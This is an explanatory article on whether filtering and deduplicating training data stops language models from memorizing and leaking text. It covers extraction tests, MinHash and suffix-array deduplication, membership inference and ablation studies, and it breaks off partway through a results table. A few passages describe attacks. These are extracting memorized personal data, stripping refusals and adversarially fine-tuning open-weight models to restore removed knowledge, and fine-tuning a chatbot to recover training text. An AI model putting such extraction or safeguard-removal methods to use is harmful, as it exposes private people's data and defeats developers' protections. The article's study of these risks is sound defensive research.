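# Does filtering training data stop a language model from leaking or misbehaving later?

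## What is filtered, and how failure is measured

Training-data filtering removes or masks text before a language model learns from it. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. It learns those probabilities from a training corpus, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Such a corpus contains private phone numbers, chapters of novels, technical detail about weapons and a lot of abusive text. Developers try to remove some of this because a model should not be able to repeat or use material it was never trained on. This reasoning is hard to test, partly because filters miss some of what they target and partly because a model can appear to remember a text that was never in its corpus.

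### From crawl to model

Most developers don't publish how they turn web pages into a finished model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the whole process, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many documents survived each step. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It first applied simple rules: a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length, checks for stray symbols and repetition within a document, and a language detector that kept only English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

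Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages, took three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. The second targeted near-duplicates, texts that differ by only a few words, such as an article reposted under another site's header. The third cut repeated strings of 500 bytes or more but kept the rest of each document. About 9.7 billion documents remained. The team then sorted them by topic and quality and reintroduced some repetition, using a sampling scheme that repeats the best documents up to seven times in the training mix and drops the worst. A developer who describes a corpus as deduplicated may therefore still have trained the model on some pages several times.

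The same team ran a separate filter over its academic PDFs for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. Whether a PDF was removed depended on the type of document. A conference paper that gives its authors' names and employers can stay, because the authors meant to publish them, but a bank statement with the same details must be removed. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

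Pretraining comes next. It is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus. Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, then 100 billion more in a shorter stage weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Fine-tuning follows, using far fewer examples to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Each stage brings in new data, so filtering the web crawl doesn't remove bad examples introduced during fine-tuning.

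Commercial developers list similar steps without giving counts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, names Common Crawl as a source, and mentions quality filtering, deduplication, safety filtering and a process to reduce personal information. An earlier privacy leaflet from OpenAI (2025) lists the steps in order: exclude known bad sources, deduplicate, mask personal details, train the model, then train it further not to repeat its data. Neither document reports how much any step removed or missed.

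### Four things to remove, three harms to prevent

Developers filter out repeated text, personally identifiable information (PII), hazardous subject matter such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, and toxic or misaligned text. The last group includes abuse, pornography, and stories in which an AI system deceives or harms people, since a model might imitate that behavior.

Developers remove repeated text and PII mainly so that the model will not leak its training text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives two reasons for deduplicating its corpus of openly licensed text: repetition harms a model's performance and increases memorization. Developers remove hazardous subject matter so that the model will not know how to do dangerous things, and toxic text so that it will not behave badly.

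Success against one of these harms is little evidence of success against the others. Deduplication leaves one copy of every virology paper, including papers that state the same fact in different words. A model trained without any virology can still recite a novel, and one that never insults anyone may know how to culture a pathogen. Researchers also measure each harm differently. They compare strings to find leaked text, set exam questions to test for dangerous knowledge, and record what the model does in test situations to check for bad behavior.

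Even for leaked text, comparing strings is not always enough. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the example of a corpus containing a sentence with John Smith's phone number. If the model later links him to that number in a quite different sentence, it reveals his private information, but a word-for-word test doesn't detect the leak.

### Memorization, extraction and the 50-token test

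A model has memorized a training passage if it gives that passage a higher probability than it would give comparable unseen text. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage word for word or nearly so. Memorized text is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and much of it never appears in the output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage.

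The usual test goes back to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The tester prompts the model with the opening of a passage known to be in the corpus and lets it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable. The paper gives the example of a corpus containing the line "My phone number is 555-6789", where a model fails if it completes the first four words with the right digits. A 50-token prompt and a 50-token target have since become the most common choice.

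How much text can be extracted depends heavily on the length of the prompt. On a test set that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) when they supplied 50 tokens, and 65% when they supplied 450. A tester who has the corpus can easily supply 450 tokens of a passage, but an outsider trying to discover an unknown text can't.

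Always taking the most probable token gives a yes or a no. Researchers can get more out of the model by computing how likely the target is when tokens are drawn at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. For a prompt p and a continuation y made of n tokens, the probability is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

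Each factor is the probability of the correct token given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. One pass through the model gives every factor, so no sampling is needed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a product of 0.1431 for a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, which means the model would produce the exact text about once in seven tries. Its most probable continuation differed slightly from the book, so the yes-or-no test would have recorded no extraction. Small differences like this are common. The share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near-verbatim matches were included.

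### Why a match alone proves nothing

A chatbot can output text that exactly matches its training data without showing that the model memorized it, because the text may have been in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this by asking the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages it was given. It correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen.

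Even serious experiments can mistake predictable text for memorized text, because a model can complete a common phrase or a list of consecutive numbers without having memorized it. Researchers can correct for this by running the same test on similar passages that cannot have been in the training data and counting only the excess over that score. Cooper and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated before the training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given a 50-token prompt and tested on the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. It also reproduced 1.84% of the unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization.

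With 50-token endings, the rate for training passages fell to 0.74%, and the floor fell much further, to 0.04%. That floor comes from a single passage that was thought to be unseen but turned out to be in the training data.

Longer endings are safer because of the product above. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, it will produce a 10-token ending about 35% of the time, but a 50-token ending only about once in 200 tries. A model can get ten tokens right through ordinary fluency, but to get fifty right it must be nearly certain at almost every step, which with prose usually means it has seen the passage before. Longer endings were also the more sensitive test when the error rate was held fixed. Cooper and colleagues scored passages by probability and set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of unseen text would pass. After subtracting false positives, the 50-token test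 found evidence of memorization for 2.64% of training passages, compared with 1.06% for the 10-token test.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls 50 tokens the field's minimum and puts it at roughly 37 words. The conversion depends on the corpus, and Carlini and colleagues got 25 words from 50 tokens because theirs included much that wasn't prose, such as source code. They also ran an informal version of the matched comparison by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%.

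A negative result is much weaker evidence. If a passage does not meet the threshold, the tester has no evidence that the model memorized it, but a different prompt might still extract it. A report that a filter cut extraction to zero therefore applies only to the prompts tested.

### What a filter catches

Precision and recall measure a filter's errors. Precision is the share of removed items that were unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter removed. If 100 of 100,000 web pages are hazardous and a filter removes 150 pages, 90 of them hazardous, its precision is 90 out of 150, or 60%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The filter has removed 60 harmless pages and left 10 hazardous ones in the data.

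At 90 percent recall, a filter would miss 970,000 hazardous pages in a corpus of 9.7 billion documents with the same proportions. Whether that matters depends on the harm. If a phone number appears on only one page, deleting that page removes it from the corpus, but hazardous pages overlap in content, so a model may learn from the remaining pages most of what it would have learned from the deleted ones. The developer can raise recall by removing anything that looks suspicious, but this lowers precision, and the harmless pages lost are likely to cover closely related topics, such as ordinary biology. Recall is also harder to measure than precision because someone has to find the unwanted pages that the filter missed.

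Two other methods work without spotting every such page in advance. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data.

### Attackers and ablations

How much a surviving page or memorized passage matters depends on who is trying to get at it. Someone who can only send queries sees only the model's text and pays for every attempt. If a passage has a one in a thousand chance of appearing, it takes about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A passage with a one in a trillion chance is practically out of reach. The company running the model can also limit prompt length, watch for suspicious traffic and train the model to refuse. These measures protect people, but they make it harder to judge how well filtering worked.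 When a chatbot declines to recite a text, an outsider cannot tell whether the text was missing from the corpus or whether later training taught the model to withhold it. Cooper describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

Someone who holds the weights has none of these limits. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its parameters, an attacker can compute exact probabilities, strip out refusals, and carry out adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore what the developer removed. The measure of a defense is then its tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore the removed ability. Filtering is attractive here because an attacker who wants knowledge that pretraining never supplied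 has to find the material and teach it to the model, whereas stripping out refusals exposes knowledge that is still in the weights.

Attacks on finished models cannot show what filtering contributed. To measure that, researchers use an ablation, in which they train otherwise matching models with and without some data and attribute any difference between them to the data. When a model's corpus is secret, an observer cannot know whether it contained a given passage. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out that even when a sentence is plainly memorized, the observer can hardly tell whether that is because the sentence is simple or because the corpus repeated it. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they added book passages, invented biographies and test questions, inserting each between 0 and 256 times. Because chance decided which passages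 got more copies, simplicity could not explain the difference in memorization. They found that a passage inserted a given number of times was memorized less when the surrounding corpus was larger.

An ablation can also show that a filter has failed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first, deleted those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. The team found near-duplicates that the exact match had missed for every leftover sequence they looked up. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the figure to about 1%. The sequences the model could still complete were largely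 predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Cooper and colleagues argue that such results do not prove that extraction is poor evidence of memorization, since a model trained on a near-duplicate of a text has, for practical purposes, seen the text. That seems right, but it also makes filtering harder, because deleting every exact copy of a passage may leave near-duplicates in the corpus.

The one serious drawback of ablations is their cost. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at an estimated $2.75 million, and an ablation at that scale would need a second run. So researchers mostly use smaller models. The largest Hubble models have 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the deletion experiment has 2.8 billion. Researchers can't tell from a result at one such size whether the effect grows or shrinks in a bigger model.

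## Removing repeated text from a web corpus

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, and picked out 1,800 that looked memorized. OpenAI checked these against the training corpus and confirmed that 604 of them, about a third, were training text. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 traced most such leaks to repetition in web corpora and measured how much deduplication helps. These founding experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small today, but developers still deduplicate in much the same way.

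### Why those 604 passages came out

Most of the recovered text was dull, including 109 pieces of news, 79 log files and error reports, and 54 licenses and copyright notices. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of those passages for private people. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The true total was probably much higher, since the team inspected only 1,800 of its 600,000 samples.

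OpenAI deduplicated GPT-2's corpus only by whole document, so a string could still recur many times within one page. Carlini and colleagues list nine random strings of 10 to 87 characters that the model reproduced, each from a single page. Such strings are good evidence of memorization because nobody could guess them. Each occurred between 10 and 311 times on its page, and GPT-2 made about 12 passes over the corpus, so even the least repeated string went through training about 120 times.

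The team used one page of Reddit links to estimate roughly how often text must be repeated before a model reproduces it. Of the 13 links they report, the largest GPT-2 model produced all ten that appeared 33 times or more, and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest GPT-2 model, less than a tenth of the size, produced none in the same test. The team recommended removing repeats within documents as well as between them. They called data cleaning "a first line of defense" because it will always miss some private data.

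### Shared strings of 50 tokens

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) followed that recommendation in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. Their main corpus was C4, a cleaned set of about 360 million web documents from Common Crawl. C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times.

The team used a suffix array to find exact repeats, because comparing every pair of documents would have taken about 65 quadrillion comparisons. They joined all the documents into one long sequence. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end of the sequence. The word "banana", for example, has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a" (starting at position 6), "ana" (4), "anana" (2), "banana" (1), "na" (5) and "nana" (3). The suffix array is the list of starting positions in that order: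 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbors because both start with "ana", which occurs at positions 4 and 2. A program can therefore find every repeated string by going down the list once and comparing each entry with the next.

Lee and colleagues looked for neighbors in the array that shared at least their first 50 tokens. When two documents shared such a string, they deleted it from one and kept the rest of that document. Strings of fewer than 10 tokens often recur in ordinary writing, but the team found no coincidences when they read through matches of 25 tokens, and they doubled that length for safety. Building the array for C4 took under 12 hours on one large machine, while training each model took five and a half days on specialized hardware.

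Exact matching misses repeated text with small edits. C4 contains many advertisements for flights that are identical except for the cities and dates. If a different word appears at least every 50 tokens, no shared string is long enough to count as a match.

### Estimating overlap with MinHash

For these near-duplicates the team used MinHash, a method from the 1990s for estimating how much two documents overlap. It treats a document as the set of all its runs of five consecutive words. The overlap of two documents, called the Jaccard index, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

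J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 100-word page has 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the old and new versions share 91 of their 101 distinct runs, an overlap of 0.90. Two scattered changes reduce the overlap to 0.81, and three reduce it to 0.73.

MinHash estimates the overlap, s, without comparing the documents run by run. A hash function turns each run of words into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The two documents' numbers match exactly when the run with the smallest number across both documents is one they share. Every run is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance of a match equals s.

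One agreement says little, so Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions, arranged in 450 groups of 20. They flagged two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. All 20 agree in a given group with probability s²⁰. The chance that this fails in every group is (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, so the chance of a flag is

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

At an overlap of 0.8, s²⁰ is about 0.0115, so with 450 groups the program flags the pair more than 99% of the time. At 0.7 it flags about 30% of pairs, and at 0.6 under 2%. Requiring 20 agreements within a group screens out weak matches, and checking 450 groups makes it likely that a strong match is found in at least one of them.

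The program then computed the exact overlap of each flagged pair and kept only pairs whose overlap and edit similarity both exceeded 0.8. Edit similarity is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer document and then subtracted from 1. The second test matters because overlap is computed from sets of word runs, which contain almost no information about order. Two pages with the same paragraphs in a different sequence overlap heavily but have low edit similarity.

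Most of the resulting clusters in C4 were pairs, but the largest contained 250,933 documents. The 0.8 cutoff misses some obvious copies, such as the 100-word page with three changed words. Near-duplicates like these are one reason models still memorize text after deduplication.

Both methods are still in use: Ettinger and colleagues used MinHash and suffix arrays for Olmo 3. They ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus, comparing documents only within each part, so near-copies of the same page could survive that step if they were in different parts.

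### Three models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on C4 as released, one on C4 without near-duplicates and one on C4 without repeated strings, each for about two passes over its data. Removing near-duplicates cut 3.04% of the documents, while removing repeated strings cut 7.18% of the tokens. The methods largely overlapped, since 77% of the documents that MinHash removed as near-duplicates also contained an exact 50-token match. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the methods removed more, 13.63% of the documents and 19.4% of the tokens, because many news sites carry the same agency story.

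The team generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model. They counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token string that appeared word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Memorized output after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as released | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

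Deduplication is often credited with a tenfold reduction in memorized output. After one training pass, removing near-duplicates achieved about that, and removing repeated strings achieved a fourteenfold reduction. After the second pass, the reductions were only sixfold and ninefold. Another pass shows the model every remaining passage again, so a developer who deduplicates and then trains for several passes loses part of the benefit.

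The models reproduced much more training text when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a document that had duplicates in the training set, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation, nearly or exactly, more than 40% of the time. The other two models did so less often, but they still copied those documents more often than unique ones. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

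Removing repeated text did not make the models worse. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. On new text with no near-copy in C4, the smaller comparison models scored about the same with or without deduplication. On Wikipedia articles, removing repeated strings lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points. The deduplicated models did worse on test documents with near-copies in the original training set, but the original model had an unfair advantage there because it had trained on nearly the same text.

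Deduplication could have drawbacks that the experiment did not measure. Lee and colleagues point out that some tasks depend on memorization, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up. They also note that notices crediting an author often recur across documents, so deduplication might remove the credit and leave the content.

### Ten copies, a thousand times the output

Removing 7% of the tokens could eliminate about nine-tenths of the copying because the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) showed this in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They counted how often each 100-character string occurred in two web corpora, sampled unprompted text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded how often each string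 appeared in the output. On average, the models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

In every model the team tested, the likelihood of generating a passage rose more steeply with the number of copies in the training data than it would if the model replayed that data at random. Under random replay, ten copies would make a passage ten times as likely. The length of the strings hardly affected this pattern, and the models rarely produced unrepeated passages.

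A thousandfold rise for ten times as many copies means that output grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. If a passage with one copy comes out at a rate c, a passage with d copies comes out at about

r(d) ≈ c × d³

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages that each appear once and one that appears ten times. If the model reproduces each single-copy passage at a rate of c, it reproduces the repeated one at 1,000c, as often as all the others combined. Deleting nine of the ten copies removes less than 1% of the text but cuts total copied output by almost half, from 2,000c to 1,001c. If output were proportional to the number of copies, the same deletion would cut it by less than 1%. Real web corpora contain millions of strings with ten or more copies, and some with tens of thousands, so most copied output comes from a small part of the text.

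Kandpal and colleagues tested this on two of the models from the C4 ablation, one trained on the original corpus and one trained without repeated strings. In a million samples from each, the original model produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from its training data and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about 20 times fewer. They also found that doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled the output of training text, however many times that text appeared in the corpus.

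The steep curve is for unprompted output, and prompted output may behave differently. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on a corpus to which they had added book excerpts, each repeated 1 to 128 times. They then gave the model 100 tokens of an excerpt and computed the probability that it would produce the next 32, counting the text as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. With ordinary left-to-right training, the model memorized little of the excerpts that appeared only a few times. With more copies, the extractable share grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, then leveled off.

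This is consistent with the earlier result, because an unprompted model has to produce the opening of a passage by chance before it can continue, whereas a prompt supplies the opening. But it suggests that cutting 128 copies to 64 gives little protection against someone who knows how a passage begins. Von Arx and Dieudonné also set the number of copies themselves, as the Hubble team did, while Kandpal and colleagues studied text that was already repeated on the web. Much of that text is templates and advertising, so some of the thousandfold difference could come from the kind of text.

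### Recognizing a leaked passage

An attacker who samples text at random also has to work out which samples are copies. This is a form of membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three detectors from the GPT-2 attack and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random copied passage above a random new one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector scored about 0.9 on passages with many copies in the training data, but all three scored close to 0.5 on passages that appeared there once.

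That score averages easy and hard cases, and an attacker needs only the easy ones. When the team set the threshold so that the detector would mistake only 0.1% of new text for training data, the best detector still identified about 10% of the passages that appeared once in the training data and as many as 60% of heavily repeated ones, while random guessing would have identified 0.1%.

Later experiments broadly confirm that text that appears only once in the training data is hard to detect. Wei and colleagues found that the best detector for an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model scored between 0.545 and 0.58 on material inserted once and about 1.0 on material inserted 256 times. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested an attack that needs far more compute because it trains many comparison models. That attack scored below 0.7 on models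 of every size after a single pass over a typical amount of data.

Deduplication weakened two of the three detectors, whose scores fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third, which compares the model with another language model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages a deduplicated model still reproduces are unusual and therefore easier to spot. An attacker gets far fewer leaked passages from such a model but can still identify them fairly reliably using the third detector.

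### When the secret appears only once

Deduplication removes extra copies, so it doesn't protect a secret that appears only once. Unrepeated text leaks at a low average rate, which is reassuring for the corpus as a whole but much less so for any one person in it. In the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, a million samples reproduced about one in 14,000 of the deduplicated training strings. That average includes both strings the model would almost never produce and strings it produces readily, and the owner of a phone number can't know which kind theirs is.

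Some documents strongly affect a model even when they appear in its training data only once. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models on each of three corpora, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared how accurately its tokens were predicted by models that had trained on it and by models that had not. The gap was widest for unusual text, such as pages in capitals, tables and mixtures of languages, and fairly wide for reports of specific events.

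Among news articles with near-duplicates, the gap tended to shrink as the number of copies grew (a correlation of −0.39), because removing a document makes little difference to what the model learns if copies remain elsewhere. The opposite happens with generated text. The models had only about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over their data, far more than is normal. Also, better prediction of a document does not mean that anyone could extract it. Still, Zhang and colleagues show that a passage can strongly affect a model without being repeated in the corpus.

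There is also no number of copies below which a secret is safe in every model. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) placed email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then prompted each model with the text that preceded them. They recovered at least half of the secrets from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B with ten copies of each, and from Gemma 3 1B with 50. They never recovered half from a fourth model, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy.

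Those counts apply to fine-tuning and would be different in pretraining, where a secret is a much smaller part of the data. But the four models trained on the same secrets, and the number of copies needed to expose half the secrets varied at least fivefold between models. Tests on pretrained models also give mixed results for personal details. *Leak It* (2026) found no detectable drop in leakage between one 2.8-billion-parameter model and its twin trained on deduplicated data. Lee and colleagues had warned that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they believed developers should never put in training data.

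## What stays memorized after deduplication

Deduplication can't protect a secret that appears only once. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that it also fails on some of the most heavily repeated passages, even though it should work well on text with many copies. In later experiments, researchers traced much of the remaining memorization to copies that differ by a few words, and tested two ways to weaken memorization without removing any text.

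### Passages with hundreds of copies

Carlini and colleagues prompted the three models from the C4 ablation with passages grouped by how often each occurred in the original corpus. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on the original corpus completed 3.6% and the model trained without repeated strings completed 1.2%. This threefold reduction is much smaller than the roughly tenfold reduction in unprompted copying that the ablation had found. Deduplication still helped with passages that had up to about 100 copies, but made no difference above that. Passages with at least 408 copies were the easiest to extract.

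If deduplication had left one copy of everything, the original number of copies should not have mattered. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some duplicates. A template that occurs thousands of times is also more likely to occur in slightly different versions.

The results were more encouraging for OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books and code. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized a smaller share of the Pile than a 125-million-parameter model trained on the Pile itself. But OPT's developers had also dropped parts of the Pile and added new sources, so deduplication may not explain the difference.

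Pythia is a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained one set on the Pile and another on a deduplicated version. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the models 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 32. The models trained on deduplicated data had memorized only slightly less than the others.

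Biderman and colleagues suggest that extra passes over the data are the cause. The deduplicated corpus is smaller, but both sets of models trained on the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated models went through their data about 1.5 times. Kandpal and colleagues had found that doubling the number of passes roughly triples the amount of training text a model outputs. By that rule, 1.5 passes would multiply the amount by about 1.9, undoing much but not all of a threefold reduction. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from unprompted output.

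The other likely reason is coarse matching. As Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye note in *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Pythia's developers used MinHash to look for near-duplicates among whole documents. This method finds an article reposted on another site, but not a paragraph that recurs on a thousand otherwise different pages.

### What an altered copy is worth

Shilov and colleagues measured how much slightly altered copies add to memorization. They studied copyright traps, unique passages that an author hides in a text to detect whether a model trained on it. A trap may need to appear up to 1,000 times, and deduplication would delete the repeats, so the team varied the copies.

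The researchers generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and hid each one ten times in a different public-domain book. One copy was unchanged. In the other nine, they replaced a set number of tokens, usually with words that another language model predicted as plausible in that position. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tested whether a detector could distinguish the original passages from similar ones that were not in the training data. As before, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

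The detector scored 0.90 when the passage appeared in ten exact copies and 0.59 when it appeared only once. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was 0.87, so almost all the effect of repetition remained. With 32 tokens replaced in each, about a third of the passage, the score was still 0.68.

In the journal version of the work, Shilov and de Montjoye express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one, and report values of up to 0.8. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), the university's announcement of that version, gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for copies with a tenth of their text changed. If each altered copy is worth a fraction ρ of an exact one, a passage with e exact copies and a altered ones has an effective count of

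n = e + ρ × a

Suppose a passage has ten exact copies and ten altered ones, and ρ is 0.8, so each altered copy counts as 0.8 of an exact one. The passage's effective count is 18. Deleting nine exact copies reduces that to 9, so a developer who believes one copy is left has only halved the model's exposure.

Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile had at least one other copy with up to four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many altered copies as exact ones. In the journal version, they describe altered copies as ubiquitous in real data and "untouched by deduplication techniques".

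Both deduplication methods used on C4 can miss copies with a few words changed. Four evenly spaced replacements in a 100-token passage leave no 50-token string in common with the original, and changing three words was enough to put a 100-word page below the MinHash cutoff.

The detection scores come from fine-tuning, where the planted text made up a far larger share of the data than it would in pretraining. They also measure whether a detector can recognize a passage, which is much easier than getting the model to recite it. The comparison between exact and altered copies is more informative than the scores, because the team tested both under the same conditions.

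### Deleting a passage and training again

If altered copies add to memorization, a model trained without any exact copy of a passage should often still be able to complete it. Liu and colleagues found this in the deletion experiment described earlier, where retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

The 40% is a share of the text that an earlier model had already memorized, and most text is never memorized. The earlier models had trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Liu and colleagues tested the opening of every document and found 76,648 sequences that the smallest model could complete and 175,813 that the largest could. The share that models could still complete after the sequences were deleted from the training data hardly changed with model size.

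Many of the passages that stayed memorized came from templates. One site about surnames uses the same paragraph for every family and changes only the name, and another uses fixed wording to give the phase of the moon for any date. Others were standard texts that many pages quote, such as a definition of dyslexia. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the procedure on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, similarly found that many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate.

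Stricter deletion helped, but it removed more of the corpus. Deleting only exact 50-token matches removed 0.05% of the corpus, and deleting every stretch that shared ten consecutive tokens with a target removed 1.6%. The five-token filter, which had cut completions to about 1%, removed 31%, and few developers would give up that much data for that result.

Liu and colleagues argue that the remaining completions come from near-copies or from guessing, and they tested the second explanation in three ways. They gave the leftover sequences to GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different corpus, and to their own model trained on separate pages from the same source. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each sequence just continued a pattern. The leftover sequences were more predictable under stricter filters by all three measures. They found no case in which a model produced a distinctive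 passage without either a similar text or an obvious pattern to follow.

A second experiment showed that a model can memorize a text from altered copies alone. The researchers chose recent texts that the models could not have seen, such as a news article, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 distorted versions of each. None of these versions shared a long run of tokens with the original. Several models could then reproduce the original almost exactly, and larger models generally did better.

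Deleting a phone number from the training data keeps a model from leaking it if the developer finds every version, because a random number is hard to guess. A famous quotation or a widely copied definition is much harder to remove because the developer has to find many more variants.

### Planting text in a clean corpus

All these experiments rely either on counting copies in text that was already on the web or on planting passages during fine-tuning. Hubble, the set of paired models introduced earlier, avoids both limitations. Wei and colleagues trained eight main models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens) and data version (with or without the planted text).

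The base corpus had already been deduplicated. Before planting text in it, the team removed 7,540 documents that matched that text, less than 0.002% of the total. The planted text, which also included Wikipedia passages and chat logs, appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer repetition levels for the smaller sets. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one in total. To check whether one type of planted text affected the results for another, the team trained three more models with one type each and got matching results.

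The table gives detection scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The scores come from the simplest detector, which uses only the probability the model assigns to each text. The book passages are about 1,000 characters long and come from little-read books, and the biographies describe invented people.

| Times inserted | Books, 1 billion parameters | Books, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
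|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

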